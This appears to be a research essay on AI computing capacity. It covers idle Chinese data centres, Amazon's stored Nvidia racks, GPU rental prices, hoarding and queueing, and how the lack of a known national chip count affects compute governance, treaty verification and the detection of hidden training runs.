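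Brokers estimate that a rental business breaks even at 60 to 70 per cent of capacity installed in racks, and a centre takes five to eight years to earn back its cost. New generations of high-end chips now come out about once a year, so a centre that waits two years for customers is offering them old hardware.

### Scarce chips next to idle ones

While the operators of these centres looked for tenants, China's leading developers could not get enough of the best chips. American export controls have covered the H100 since 2022, so Nvidia could not freely sell even the H100s that appear in Chinese rental advertisements. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are scarcer still. 偏科声 reports that renting a B200 costs more than $8 an hour, up from a year earlier, and that Alibaba's cloud has almost no idle chips.

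An empty data centre in a small city could do little to ease the shortage, because it had too few chips to train a large model, and they were often too old. Export controls may also have added to the surplus by encouraging local investors to buy whatever chips they could get, including early Chinese ones with immature software.

Some Chinese-made chips sit idle while others are in short supply. 偏科声 describes little-used clusters of them in smaller cities, but also reports that ByteDance and Alibaba have bought up Huawei's available Ascend chips while Tencent and Baidu wait. A large technology company can pay engineers to adapt its software and spread the cost over tens of thousands of chips, but a city with a few hundred can't. The idle clusters are therefore poor evidence that Chinese chips are useless, and the long queue for new chips doesn't reliably indicate that existing ones are in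 use.

### One network for scattered capacity

The government has responded by trying to find the spare capacity and sell it. From April 2025, planning offices in many provinces surveyed the computing power in their areas. In July, Reuters reported (Malay Mail, 2025) that the state planner was assessing the whole sector. The industry ministry was working with the three state telecoms companies on a network to connect the data centres, and the government wanted a state-run cloud service to sell their unused capacity. The planner also set a goal of having at least 60 per cent of data centres online by the end of the year, according to Sixth Tone. A centre can be online with most of its racks empty, so meeting that goal would not have required many customers.

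Under the plan, each centre reports its capacity and load to a provincial platform, which passes the data to a national one. Providers offer their spare capacity in an online marketplace, where companies can rent it much as they would from an ordinary cloud. A dispatcher then sends each job to a centre with suitable free machines, over fast links between regions. Zhang (2026), in *National computing grid to become 'public utility'*, describes the aim as making AI computing as easy to get as electric light, in a project that will take decades.

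The monitoring has advanced furthest. *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (林, 2026) reports that the industry ministry's China Computing Platform had connected ten provinces by August 2025 and all 31 on the mainland by September 2026. It also lists unclear totals and slow monitoring among the problems that China had faced. The government had thus been publishing a national figure for years while its officials were unsure how much capacity it represented.

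The National Data Administration runs a second platform. CGTN (2026) reported that a national platform had connected 1,370 of the country's 1,880 EFLOP/s by the spring, or 73 per cent. In August the administration's platform covered 1,450 EFLOP/s, according to 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). If both figures describe the same platform, its coverage had fallen to 66 per cent of the June total, because China was installing computing power faster than officials could connect it.

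Less is known about sales, because neither platform has published the chip-hours it has sold or any change in how busy the connected centres are. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports that the ministry's marketplace has over 10,000 registered business users, more than 200 providers and about 2,000 products. These figures show that people have signed up, but not whether anyone has rented chips. 林 lists putting nationwide dispatch into practice among the next steps, and the administration's platform, which more than 20 dispatching organisations have joined, still has "trial and verification" in its name.

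The comparison with electricity also has limits, because a lamp works with current from any power station, but software written for an Nvidia GPU won't run unchanged on a Huawei chip. Zheng made the same objection in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, pointing out that chips differ in performance, software and connections, so total capacity can be adequate and still not include what a customer needs. A network can help a good centre that customers have overlooked, but it can do much less for one with the wrong chips, unless its customers have small jobs that would run anywhere.

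### Whether demand has caught up

Use of AI in China has grown rapidly since Chen's article. Chinese users and companies processed just over 1 trillion tokens a day at the start of 2025, 100 trillion at the end of that year and 140 trillion by March 2026, according to National Data Administration figures republished by the Fujian provincial government (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, the number of tokens rose by 40 per cent, while the official total for AI computing capacity rose by 18 per cent. Tokens are a rough measure of computing work, because small models need far less computing per token than large ones. Still, when use grows this much faster than capacity, some idle machines would normally come into use.

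Rents suggest that the Chinese market for H100s has begun to recover. 中财网's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026) reports that the monthly rent for an H100 server around Beijing rose 48 per cent, from 65,000 yuan in June 2026 to 96,000 in November. That is above the 75,000 in Chen's article but still little more than half the peak. 偏科声 had listed the H100 among the chips that owners could no longer rent out, but it relied on an international price index and followed it only to the middle of 2026. The Chinese market had probably begun to recover by the time 偏科声's article appeared in late October.

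The financial website also quotes analysts who expect China's demand for computing to grow by 417 per cent and supply by 128 per cent. A manager at Tencent's cloud business told the November meeting that demand was growing three times faster than supply. Both claims may well rest on the same figures, since 417 is about three times 128. Both also come from people who gain when customers expect a shortage, because they sell computing power or promote shares in companies that do. The rents are better evidence because they are market prices rather than forecasts.

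None of this shows that the idle centres of 2025 are now full. Liang still described underused low- and mid-range capacity in July 2026, and in November Zheng said that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time". Demand has probably absorbed most of the Nvidia capacity in large, well-run clusters, while many small centres with older or Chinese chips remain underused. The low average in 偏科声 is consistent with this, though it may be based on data from before the recovery.

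AI computing is moving towards cheap electricity, which could bring more work to data centres in western China. 钛媒体's *中国AI热潮，正把数据中心“搬”向草原* ("China's AI boom is moving data centres to the grasslands") reports that more than 80 per cent of China's AI computing power is now in the eight regions the government chose as national hubs. But three of those hubs are the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Hong Kong, so the figure doesn't show how much of the computing power is in the west, or how much of that western capacity is being used.

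偏科声 counts more than 500 AI data centres in use in June 2026 and almost 400 under construction or planned. In September the industry ministry set a target of 9,800 EFLOP/s for 2030, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Reaching that target from the latest total requires growth of about 37 per cent a year, compared with 146 per cent over the past year, so builders could meet it even if construction slowed sharply. The target is a sum of rated speeds, so an idle chip would count towards it as much as a busy one.

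## Stored chips, rising prices and why shortage and idle capacity coexist

Many of China's idle data centres had chips and electricity but too few customers, whereas some of Amazon's American sites have been short of electricity. In October 2026 Business Insider reported, citing internal documents and a recording of a staff meeting, that Amazon was accepting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware before it had the power to run it. Prasad Kalyanaraman, the manager in charge of Amazon's AI infrastructure, still expects demand for computing power to exceed supply in 2027.

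### Racks that arrive before the power

The hardware comes in racks, each holding 72 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Amazon used to pay for the racks only after installing them, and suppliers financed them until then, according to Wallstreetcn's *媒体爆料* (2026), a Chinese account of the report. Under a new procedure called Early Rack Receipt, Amazon takes ownership sooner because it fears the scarce hardware would otherwise go to somebody else, according to SecurityDog's *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* (2026).

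Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion worth of racks in August and roughly $3 billion a month after that, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026). Some sites had room for the racks but not enough electricity, so Amazon stored them in "intermediary" warehouses. One team complained in emails that it had no clear forecast for installing them.

Amazon's spokesperson called storing finished racks "best business practice" and denied that the company as a whole lacked a plan for installing them. The denial doesn't contradict the emails, since one supply team may not know what the construction department has planned. A company that installs thousands of racks also needs some stock near its sites.

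The sums convert into chips with a price per rack. Ed Zitron, a writer and prominent critic of the AI industry, used $3 million for the preceding model in Where's Your Ed At's *The AI Industry Is Lying To You*. At that price, $5 billion buys about 120,000 chips and $3 billion buys 72,000. At the 2,090 watts per chip that Epoch AI's figures imply for Abilene, the monthly 72,000 need about 150 megawatts. (GB300 racks probably cost more, which would mean fewer chips, but each chip also draws more power.)

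These are the amounts Amazon expected to receive, not the amounts in storage. The stock in the warehouses also depends on how long a rack stays there:

value in storage = monthly intake × average months in storage

If every rack passes through a warehouse, an average stay of one month would mean $3 billion worth of racks in storage at any one time, and an average stay of six months would mean $18 billion. The published accounts don't give the average stay.

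Electricity is short in particular places and at particular times. Amazon operates 13.9 gigawatts of data centres in the United States and has another 44 gigawatts in development, according to figures from the research firm Cleanview, quoted by Wallstreetcn. But power lines, cooling equipment and buildings are ready at different times. In west Texas, Amazon is paying for workers' housing because plumbers and electricians are scarce. It also tracks "Secured Power at Risk" on a dashboard, which includes grid connections it could lose if it misses a construction deadline.

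Even a working site can lose power temporarily. Entergy, a utility in Mississippi, warned Amazon in 2026 that it would have to start taking Amazon's data centres off the grid at peak times, according to The Information's *How Amazon Rewired Its Data Centers After Mississippi Power Warning*.

Under Early Rack Receipt, chips enter a count by ownership sooner but don't start computing any earlier. The Financial Times reported in October that Amazon is seeking to sell about $8 billion worth of Nvidia chips to an outside company and rent them back. That deal would remove the chips from Amazon's total in a count by ownership, even though nobody would move them.

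### Zitron's $200 billion

In *Where're All The AI Chips?*, Zitron (2026) made the far larger claim in September that more than $200 billion worth of GPUs were in warehouses. He started from the roughly $374 billion that large cloud companies list in their accounts as "construction in progress", which covers assets acquired but not yet in use. If he is right, stored GPUs make up more than half of that total.

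Construction in progress also includes unfinished buildings, substations, generators and cooling equipment, as well as GPUs that technicians are installing or testing. It can include ordinary servers, network switches, chips that Google and Amazon design themselves, and Amazon's retail warehouses.

Buildings alone probably can't account for most of the $374 billion. Spending on data centre buildings in the United States, excluding servers and racks, has reached a yearly pace of $85 billion (Downing, 2026, *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*). Two years at that pace would total $170 billion, and some of those buildings belong to developers who lease them out. The cloud companies also build abroad, but equipment of some kind seems to make up a large part of the item.

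Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that computing equipment makes up about two thirds of the cost of an AI campus, and that Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will together invest more than $800 billion in 2026. If two thirds of that investment also goes on computing equipment, they will buy about $530 billion worth that year. The value of equipment bought but not yet in use at any time then depends on the average delay between purchase and use.

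| Average delay | Equipment bought but not yet in use |
|---|---|
| 2 months | $89 billion |
| 3 months | $133 billion |
| 4.5 months | $200 billion |
| 6 months | $267 billion |
| 12 months | $533 billion |

Epoch AI's estimates of running chips assume a delay of one quarter between purchase and use, or two in the slower case, so it is quite possible that $200 billion worth of equipment has been bought but is not yet in use. But much of it would be in transit or half installed, and not all of it would be GPUs. Zitron writes that buyers take "years" to install Nvidia's chips. His own total is too small for that to be the average, because even a one-year delay would leave more equipment waiting than the whole $374 billion.

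Amazon's emails also suggest a smaller sum. If every rack delivered over a full year, at $3 billion a month, were still in storage, the total would be $36 billion. Other companies store chips too, but nobody has published their figures.

Zitron's best evidence is about Microsoft. With The Guardian, he obtained data from a person familiar with the company's capacity, showing about 2.2 million chips. He calculates that these cost around $50 billion and used just under 2 gigawatts. Bloomberg later reported that only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts were for AI chips. Zitron infers that most of Microsoft's GPUs are in storage, and cites a remark by its chief executive, Satya Nadella, about chips "sitting in inventory".

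The 2 gigawatts show that Microsoft's AI capacity is much smaller than its total capacity. Zitron cannot show that most of Microsoft's GPUs are in storage without also knowing how many it has bought. At first, he could not tell whether the data included chips set aside for OpenAI, which was renting 1.9 gigawatts from all its suppliers at the end of 2025. In October 2025, Nadella described what could happen when a company has chips but no finished buildings, but he gave no quantity.

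A more direct test would compare the power all AI chips need with the power AI data centres have. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, based on multiplying the chips' rated power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling. If AI data centres had 24 gigawatts, a fifth of the chips would seem to lack power. But with a multiplier of 2, the chips would need only 24 gigawatts and the gap would disappear.

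The other half of the comparison is missing anyway, because large cloud companies don't disclose how much capacity they have available, as Where's Your Ed At complained in May. Nvidia may know more. Its chief executive said in September that it tracks "every single gigawatt of land, power and shell" (a shell is a building without its equipment), according to The Information's *How Nvidia Is Trying to Solve the Data Center Power Bottleneck*.

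Analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis reject the idea that construction has stalled. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) report that their end-of-2026 forecast for the data centres that North American hyperscalers build for themselves changed by only about 1 per cent in six months. Their forecast for space in other companies' data centres changed by less than 5 per cent. They think most cancelled projects were announcements without a site, money or a grid connection. In Texas, requests for large new connections had reached 410 gigawatts by April, nearly five times the state's record demand.

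The analysts also document real delays. The cloud company Nebius planned to have 100 megawatts running in New Jersey by the end of 2025, but satellite images from mid-December indicated about 25. At Abilene's power per chip, the missing 75 megawatts would have run 36,000 B200s. In New Mexico, Oracle told investors it would hand over a campus in the first half of 2027, but the analysts expect 2029 because the gas pipeline for the campus's power plant lacks approval. If Oracle ordered chips for 2027, they would have to be installed elsewhere or stored for two years.

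In SemiAnalysis's *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) count over 24 gigawatts in an advanced stage of construction at 40 campuses, all due in 2027. They forecast more than 50 gigawatts that year, about twice what the investor Brad Gerstner expects. If they are right, memory and processors could become scarcer than power. Their figures make it less likely that chips will wait for years, but do not rule out large stocks, because a forecast can be right for the whole continent while chips wait at individual sites. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to investors and energy companies, and Zitron sells a newsletter to readers who doubt the boom, so both have a reason to please their audiences.

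### Prices for chips that have power

Chips in storage supply no computing time, so rental prices reflect the shortage of installed, powered chips. The following prices are for renting one GPU for one hour. The B200 prices come from an index by the data company Silicon Data, as quoted by Wallstreetcn. The H100 prices come from *Is AI Computing Power Becoming a Commodity?* (Belt and Thomas, 2026).

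| Date | Chip | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | H100 | about $8 (peak) |
| Late 2025 | H100 | $1.96 |
| January 2026 | B200 | $4.29 (low for the year) |
| March 2026 | B200 | $6.11 (record) |
| April 2026 | H100 | $2.64 |
| October 2026 | B200 | $6.01 |

The H100's price fell by three quarters in less than two years, and by April it had risen about a third from that low. Amazon raised its price for reserved H200s by 15 per cent in January 2026, citing supply and demand. TechNewsWorld describes the increase as a break with two decades of falling prices at Amazon's cloud. The affected customers book a block of chips for fixed dates, so they were paying more for reserved access as well as for computing time.

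The B200 price rose 40 per cent between January and October, but it had already been above its October level in March. It stayed near its record even though the world's stock of AI computing power is growing 2.6-fold a year. This counts against Zitron's comparison of GPUs to the unsold Atari games that ended up buried in New Mexico, because people were paying well for any GPU they could switch on. A Goldman Sachs trader wrote in October that even the A100, a chip from 2020, was holding its rental price.

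But the index covers short-term rentals outside the hyperscalers, and most large users buy under private long-term contracts. Different indices can also show quite different prices for the same GPU on the same day. Belt and Thomas say the H100's price has risen by an average of 2.2 per cent a month since January 2025. That would compound to 39 per cent by April 2026, but the highest rise they report is 25 per cent, so the individual prices are safer to use than the average.

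The market may have shifted toward surplus in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply" that had built up within weeks. A power shortage alone could leave servers unsold because buyers had nowhere to plug them in, but rents for chips already running would stay high. Falling rents suggest that demand has weakened or that a lot of new capacity has come into service. A few weeks of falling rents are not enough to show which. Large developers may still be short of big clusters while small blocks become cheaper.

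### The hoarding argument

Power explains why some chips never start, but plenty of chips in service are idle too, as Cast AI's 5 per cent average for its customers suggests. Cast AI and several of the specialists quoted by TechNewsWorld blame hoarding. Their argument has four parts:

1. A company that gives up chips will find it slow and hard to get them back.
2. Going without chips when it needs them would cost the company more than leaving them idle.
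3. Each company therefore keeps what it has.
4. Fewer chips reach the market, which makes everybody more anxious to keep theirs.

For most of 2026, companies had reason to worry that they couldn't get large blocks of recent chips back if they gave them up. Belt and Thomas report that only 1 per cent of data centre space was empty and that customers had committed to about 92 per cent of new capacity before it was built. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that even Nvidia's own research teams were competing for GPUs in April. A company that uses eight older GPUs has less reason to worry, because many smaller clouds rent them out, and November's unsold servers reduce the risk further.

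**The cost of going without** varies much more between companies. At $2.64 an hour, 100 idle H100s cost about $193,000 a month. Suppose a company has a 10 per cent chance each month of needing them and being unable to rent replacements. Keeping them pays only if the shortage would cost it more than $1.93 million. A laboratory that might have to postpone a new model could easily lose that much, but an insurer testing a chatbot probably wouldn't. Alvin Nguyen of the research firm Forrester told TechNewsWorld that few companies other than AI start-ups and cloud providers have uses that would justify buying too many GPUs.

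Companies often keep chips even when the calculation above weighs against it, because the team that requests GPUs is usually not the one that pays for them, as DevZero's founder, Debo Ray, pointed out. That team is therefore hurt by a shortage but not by idle chips. Contracts also limit customers that have reserved too much capacity. They can often do little except sell it back to the original seller, according to Belt and Thomas, although marketplaces such as SF Compute now allow resale. At Alibaba, departments that can reclaim a GPU within seconds do lend it out, which suggests that many holders mainly want to be sure of getting their chips back.

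Low readings are not proof of hoarding, though, because a GPU that runs a busy chatbot can also show them.

Hoarding can leave buyers without chips even when there are enough in total. For example, a country might have 800 chips and ten firms that each need 60 on average and 100 on their busiest days. If eight firms hold 100 chips each, the other two have none and can't work, while on average 320 chips are idle. One shared pool would serve all ten firms if their busy days rarely coincided, so that together they almost never needed more than 750 chips.

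It is less clear that the shortage then feeds itself. Higher rents make chips harder to replace, but also more expensive to hoard, so some holders will release them. The spiral continues only while holders' fear of being unable to replace their chips grows faster than the cost of keeping them. It can also reverse, because a company that expects rents to fall has no reason to pay for idle chips, and the chips it releases push rents down further. That may be part of what happened in November, but nobody has published figures on who released chips or why.

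Amazon's early purchases fit the same pattern one step earlier in the supply chain. The company pays for racks it can't yet run so that a rival won't get them. This worsens the shortage only if the rival has the power to run them, and it often won't, because so little data centre space is empty.

### Chips that cannot replace one another

A buyer needs chips that suit the job. They must be recent enough and have enough memory for the model. If the job is large, they must be on one fast network. They may have to be in a certain country, because of privacy law or because the data are there and are expensive to move. The holder's contract must also allow somebody else to use them.

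Suppose 10,000 chips are idle. Half are recent enough, a third are in large enough clusters, half are in the right country and half are under contracts that allow subletting. If these properties are unrelated, the number that suits the buyer is

10,000 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 ≈ 417

The shares are invented, but several mild conditions together can exclude nearly all capacity. Belt and Thomas compare computing power with oil, which tankers carry to wherever the price is highest. A GPU in Virginia can't serve a customer whose work has to stay in Frankfurt. China's remote data centres have a similar problem.

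One part of a company can run short of chips even when another part has many. Amazon's retail business ran short of GPUs although Amazon runs the world's largest cloud, according to internal documents described by Data Center Dynamics. One December document contained a forecast that the supply of machines with eight H100s would improve only "slightly" by early the next year. The cloud division had presumably promised many of its chips to paying customers. Amazon later said that those estimates were out of date and that it had "ample GPU capacity".

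### Queues before the machines are full

Some waiting would remain even if every chip were identical and nobody hoarded. Jobs arrive at irregular times and take different lengths of time, so several may arrive while a machine is busy and none while it is free. For a single machine, the simplest model of a queue gives

average waiting time = load ÷ (1 − load) × average job length

Load here is the share of time a job holds the machine, so it corresponds to the allocation rate, not to how much of the chips' computing capacity the job uses. The formula assumes that jobs arrive at random, that their lengths vary randomly around the average (with many short jobs and a few very long ones), and that the machine runs them in order of arrival. The table applies it to jobs that average four hours. The last column uses a standard extension of the formula for ten identical machines that share one queue.

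| Load | Time idle | Load ÷ (1 − load) | Average wait, one machine | Average wait, ten machines sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 4 hours | about 2 minutes |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 36 hours | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 76 hours | 6 hours 40 minutes |

When a machine is in use 90 per cent of the time, a user still waits a day and a half for it on average. Raising the load to 95 per cent halves the idle time but more than doubles the wait. An operator who wants short queues therefore has to leave some capacity idle, and a chatbot company has to leave more because its users won't wait even a minute.

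Sharing machines shortens waits considerably. If ten laboratories each had one machine at 90 per cent load, their users would wait 36 hours on average. If they pooled the machines, the average wait would fall below three hours, with the same chips doing the same work. A job that needs all ten machines at once gets no such benefit because it has to wait until all of them are free, so large jobs can wait for days in clusters where small ones start quickly.

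When a system is nearly full, a little extra capacity also shortens waits considerably. Adding 6 per cent more machines lowers the load from 95 to 90 per cent and cuts the average wait by more than half. Hoarding has the opposite effect, so withdrawing a few per cent of the chips from a busy market can lengthen the wait for everyone.

### Which idle chips would relieve the shortage

Released chips help only if they have power and suit a job that is waiting.

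| Idle chips | Why they are idle | Would releasing them help? |
|---|---|---|
| Racks in Amazon's warehouses | No power at the site | Only if another company has power for them |
| H200s in Hong Kong | Beijing has not approved large-scale imports | Yes, in a data centre with power |
| GPUs that businesses rent but rarely use | Fear of losing them, or nobody checks the bill | Yes, mostly for small jobs |
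| Chips reserved for a project that is not ready | Fixed assignment | Yes, if the project can get them back |
| Spare capacity for busy hours | The service needs it at its peak | Only for jobs that can stop at short notice |
| Unused units inside a working chip | Waiting for memory or the network | Hardly |
| Small, old or remote clusters | Few suitable customers | Only for jobs that can run there |

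The chips that are easiest to release would mainly help universities, start-ups and small firms. These are rented GPUs that already have power and that companies could hand back within a week, but they are scattered in small groups across thousands of accounts. A frontier developer couldn't train a leading model on them because it needs tens of thousands of recent chips on one network. The stored racks could supply those once they have power.

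## What an unknown total means for governing AI through compute

Because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of recent chips on one network, many researchers think governments could oversee AI by overseeing the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes this case at length. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm once it is public, but a chip is a physical object with limited capacity. A government that controls chips, or at least knows about them, could see who is developing powerful AI, steer computing power towards useful projects and enforce rules. The argument's four premises are that chips are detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that only a few firms make them. A known total for each country is not among these premises, but the lack of one weakens some of them more than others.

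Large sites for training AI are detectable because they hold thousands of chips and use a lot of power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the lower limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. These draw roughly 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of that size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. The limit is based mainly on one test of a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four below. More effort might find smaller sites, but this kind of detection still produces a list of large sites rather than a national total.

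Chips are excludable, meaning their owner can cut off anyone else's access to them. A government can use this only if it knows which owner to give orders to. Nobody has publicly established who has the 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's sites, so no government can order their holder to cut off particular users.

Sastry and colleagues also write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". An inspector can easily measure the chips they can see by counting them and looking up their rated speed, but a country's total is not yet easy to measure because most of the chips belong to companies that don't publish how many they have.

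The premise about the makers is the best supported. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Counting chips at a few factories is much easier than counting them at thousands of data centres, but a factory count doesn't show where the chips went. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. They expect about a million to remain unaccounted for even after further work.

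### Five decisions and the number each needs

Governments can make several important decisions about chips without a national count.

| Decision | What officials need to know | National count needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing out public chips | How many chips the state has, and how busy each user keeps them | No |
| Funding new chips | What domestic users can get now, and what they lack | A rough one helps |
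| Enforcing export controls | Where particular chips are and who has them | No, unless the rule sets a limit per country |
| Overseeing large training runs | Which large clusters exist and who uses them | No |
| Verifying an international limit or pause | The largest number of chips that could be undeclared | Yes, with evidence that it is complete |

A ministry that allocates its own chips can rely on its own records. South Korea's agency, for example, can take back underused GPUs without knowing how many Samsung has.

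Funding decisions can tolerate a fairly large error. Suppose a country wants its researchers to have 5,000 chips and estimates that they have 2,000 now, give or take 20 per cent. It needs to buy between 2,600 and 3,400. It can order 2,600, see how busy they are and then decide whether to order more. A count of every chip in the country wouldn't improve this decision much, because researchers can't use chips that a bank keeps for itself.

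Export officials have to follow particular chips. The gap at Megaspeed would be just as suspicious whatever the total number of chips in Malaysia or Singapore. Avellar points out that checking a buyer's identity before export can't show what happens to the chips afterwards. C4ADS (2026) therefore calls for meaningful checks on users after the sale.

One American rule did set a limit for each country. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped what most countries outside a group of close allies could import between 2025 and 2027. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025), the cap was 790 million points of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number:

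- one H100: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 points
- the cap: 790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 50,000 H100s

Even this rule required only a running total of new imports, not a count of the chips already in the country. Cloud companies vetted by the American government could also build data centres outside the cap. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. According to Fudan University, the Commerce Department considered a framework in 2026 that would have based licences on how much computing power a company wanted to acquire, but dropped it before issuing it. That approach would have required figures for each buyer.

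To oversee large training runs, a regulator needs a list of clusters. Running at 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed, about 3,200 H100s can reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and about 32,000 can reach California's threshold of 10^26. A list of all clusters with at least 3,000 H100-equivalents, and of the companies that use them, would cover single-cluster runs that reach either threshold within 90 days. The regulator could find many of the clusters above 10,000 in satellite images but would need operators' reports for the rest. A country could have a million chips and nothing on the list if the chips were in clusters of 100.

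An international limit is harder to verify because a party may hide chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of such rules into verifying that the declared uses of chips follow the rules and verifying that there are no undeclared uses. For the second task, inspectors need an upper limit on how many chips could be missing from the count, but not an exact total.

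### What 100,000 missing chips could do

Suppose a country declares a million H100-equivalents and the true number could be 10 per cent higher. At most 100,000 are then missing. If they all trained one model for 90 days at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they would perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

where 10^15 is roughly an H100's rated speed in operations per second and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. That is about 30 times the EU's threshold and three times California's. Neither law forbids a run of that size. As Rahman (2026) explains in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, the EU requires the developer to test the model for safety, and California requires transparency and reports of incidents. Proposed treaties would ban runs above a limit, and the four that name one, among the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, range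 from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

| Threshold | FLOP | Time 100,000 H100s need to reach it | H100s that reach it in 90 days | Share of one million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 7 hours | 320 | 0.03% |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 3 days | 3,200 | 0.3% |
| California's law | 10^26 | 29 days | 32,000 | 3% |
| Highest proposed limit | 10^27 | 289 days | 320,000 | 32% |

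The last column shows how accurate a count of one million chips would have to be to rule out a hidden 90-day run. Under the strictest limit, inspectors could miss no more than about 320 chips. If the hidden run could last two years, they could miss only about an eighth as many.

Public estimates are far less accurate than this, though intelligence agencies may know more. Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled into China is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, 13 times the 100,000 in the example.

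But a count can be wrong without anyone having a secret cluster. It could be too high. If it is too low, many of the missing chips are probably in ordinary server rooms and belong to many different owners. The 3 × 10^26 FLOP is the most computation the missing chips could do if one organisation controlled them all and could make them work together.

### Whether scattered chips matter

A critic could object that 100,000 chips in a thousand server rooms are not a cluster. They have different owners, and chips that train a model together normally exchange results constantly over a very fast network. On this view, inspectors can ignore small sites and look for big ones.

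The reply to this objection is that an organisation could deliberately spread a training run over many sites. Rahman estimates from a simulation that such a run could exceed every existing threshold, though at a cost that rises steeply for the largest models. The largest published run of this kind that Rahman cites used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) found it unclear whether these methods can keep up with the frontier. So the objection holds for chips owned by many unrelated parties, but it doesn't rule out a deliberate effort by a rich company or a state.

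Using many sites also gives inspectors more chances to find one. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, considers sites with 16 H100s each. With cooling, such a site draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households, and it draws it day and night. If it has its own electricity meter, this pattern stands out. If it is part of a larger business, inspectors have to visit a random sample of businesses. Parshall estimates that a run of 10^26 FLOP within two years would need about 131 of these sites, and that 235,000 places in the United States could host one. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, inspectors need roughly

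visits = 3 × possible sites ÷ hidden sites = 3 × 235,000 ÷ 131 ≈ 5,400

or 2,700 a year. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, because the inspectors accept a one in 20 chance of finding nothing.) America's workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so this is feasible. A smaller run is harder to find. For 10^25 FLOP there would be only about 13 sites, and Parshall's estimate rises to 24,000 visits a year.

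If the inspectors found nothing in those visits, they still wouldn't know how many chips the country had, but they could be fairly confident that nobody was running a network of that size. So a good sample can provide the upper limit a treaty needs without a full count.

Parshall assumes that a visit to the right place always uncovers the chips. With less favourable assumptions about where somebody might hide them, the number of visits rises from 2,700 a year to about 6,700. The method also relies on trustworthy electricity data, which a government can get at home but not from a rival state that controls its own meters. The domestic case has a precedent in British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing power at up to about 4,000 sites, each using roughly as much as 16 H100s with their cooling. The utility BC Hydro cut the theft by more than 80 per cent by comparing readings from different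 points in the grid.

### A register from the factory onward

A register would record each chip when it is made and follow it from owner to owner. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out an early version:

1. An international group of governments monitors production at the factories that can make advanced chips. In 2023 there were fewer than two dozen.
2. Each company that handles the chips on the way to the buyer is responsible for any that disappear while it has them.
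3. When a chip reaches its final owner, the register links its unique number to that owner.
4. The owner reports when it sells the chip or the chip breaks.
5. Inspectors choose chips from the register at random and ask their owners to produce them.

Random checks are efficient. If 1 per cent of the registered chips have gone missing, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, whether the register lists 10,000 chips or 10 million. But these checks can't reveal chips that were never registered, because inspectors can only sample from the register.

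Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations. Baker and colleagues treat such a register as one way for owners to declare their chips. They think a list of individual chips would help inspectors but isn't strictly necessary, since owners could declare whole clusters instead. They also consider lists of who owns chips to be less sensitive than records of what the chips do, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

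The hard part is accounting for chips that makers have already sold. When Shavit wrote, there were hundreds of thousands of them, and he warned that governments might be unable to find some. A training run small enough to fit on unregistered chips could escape inspection, so these chips limit how small a run inspectors can verify. By mid-2026, makers had sold the equivalent of around 31 million H100s.

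If the world's stock of chips keeps growing at its current rate, chips that predate a register will make up only 16 per cent of the stock two years after the register starts. But a treaty that paused AI development would probably also slow or stop that growth, and these unregistered chips would then remain most of the stock until they wore out. A register that started before any treaty would therefore be much more useful than one that started with it.

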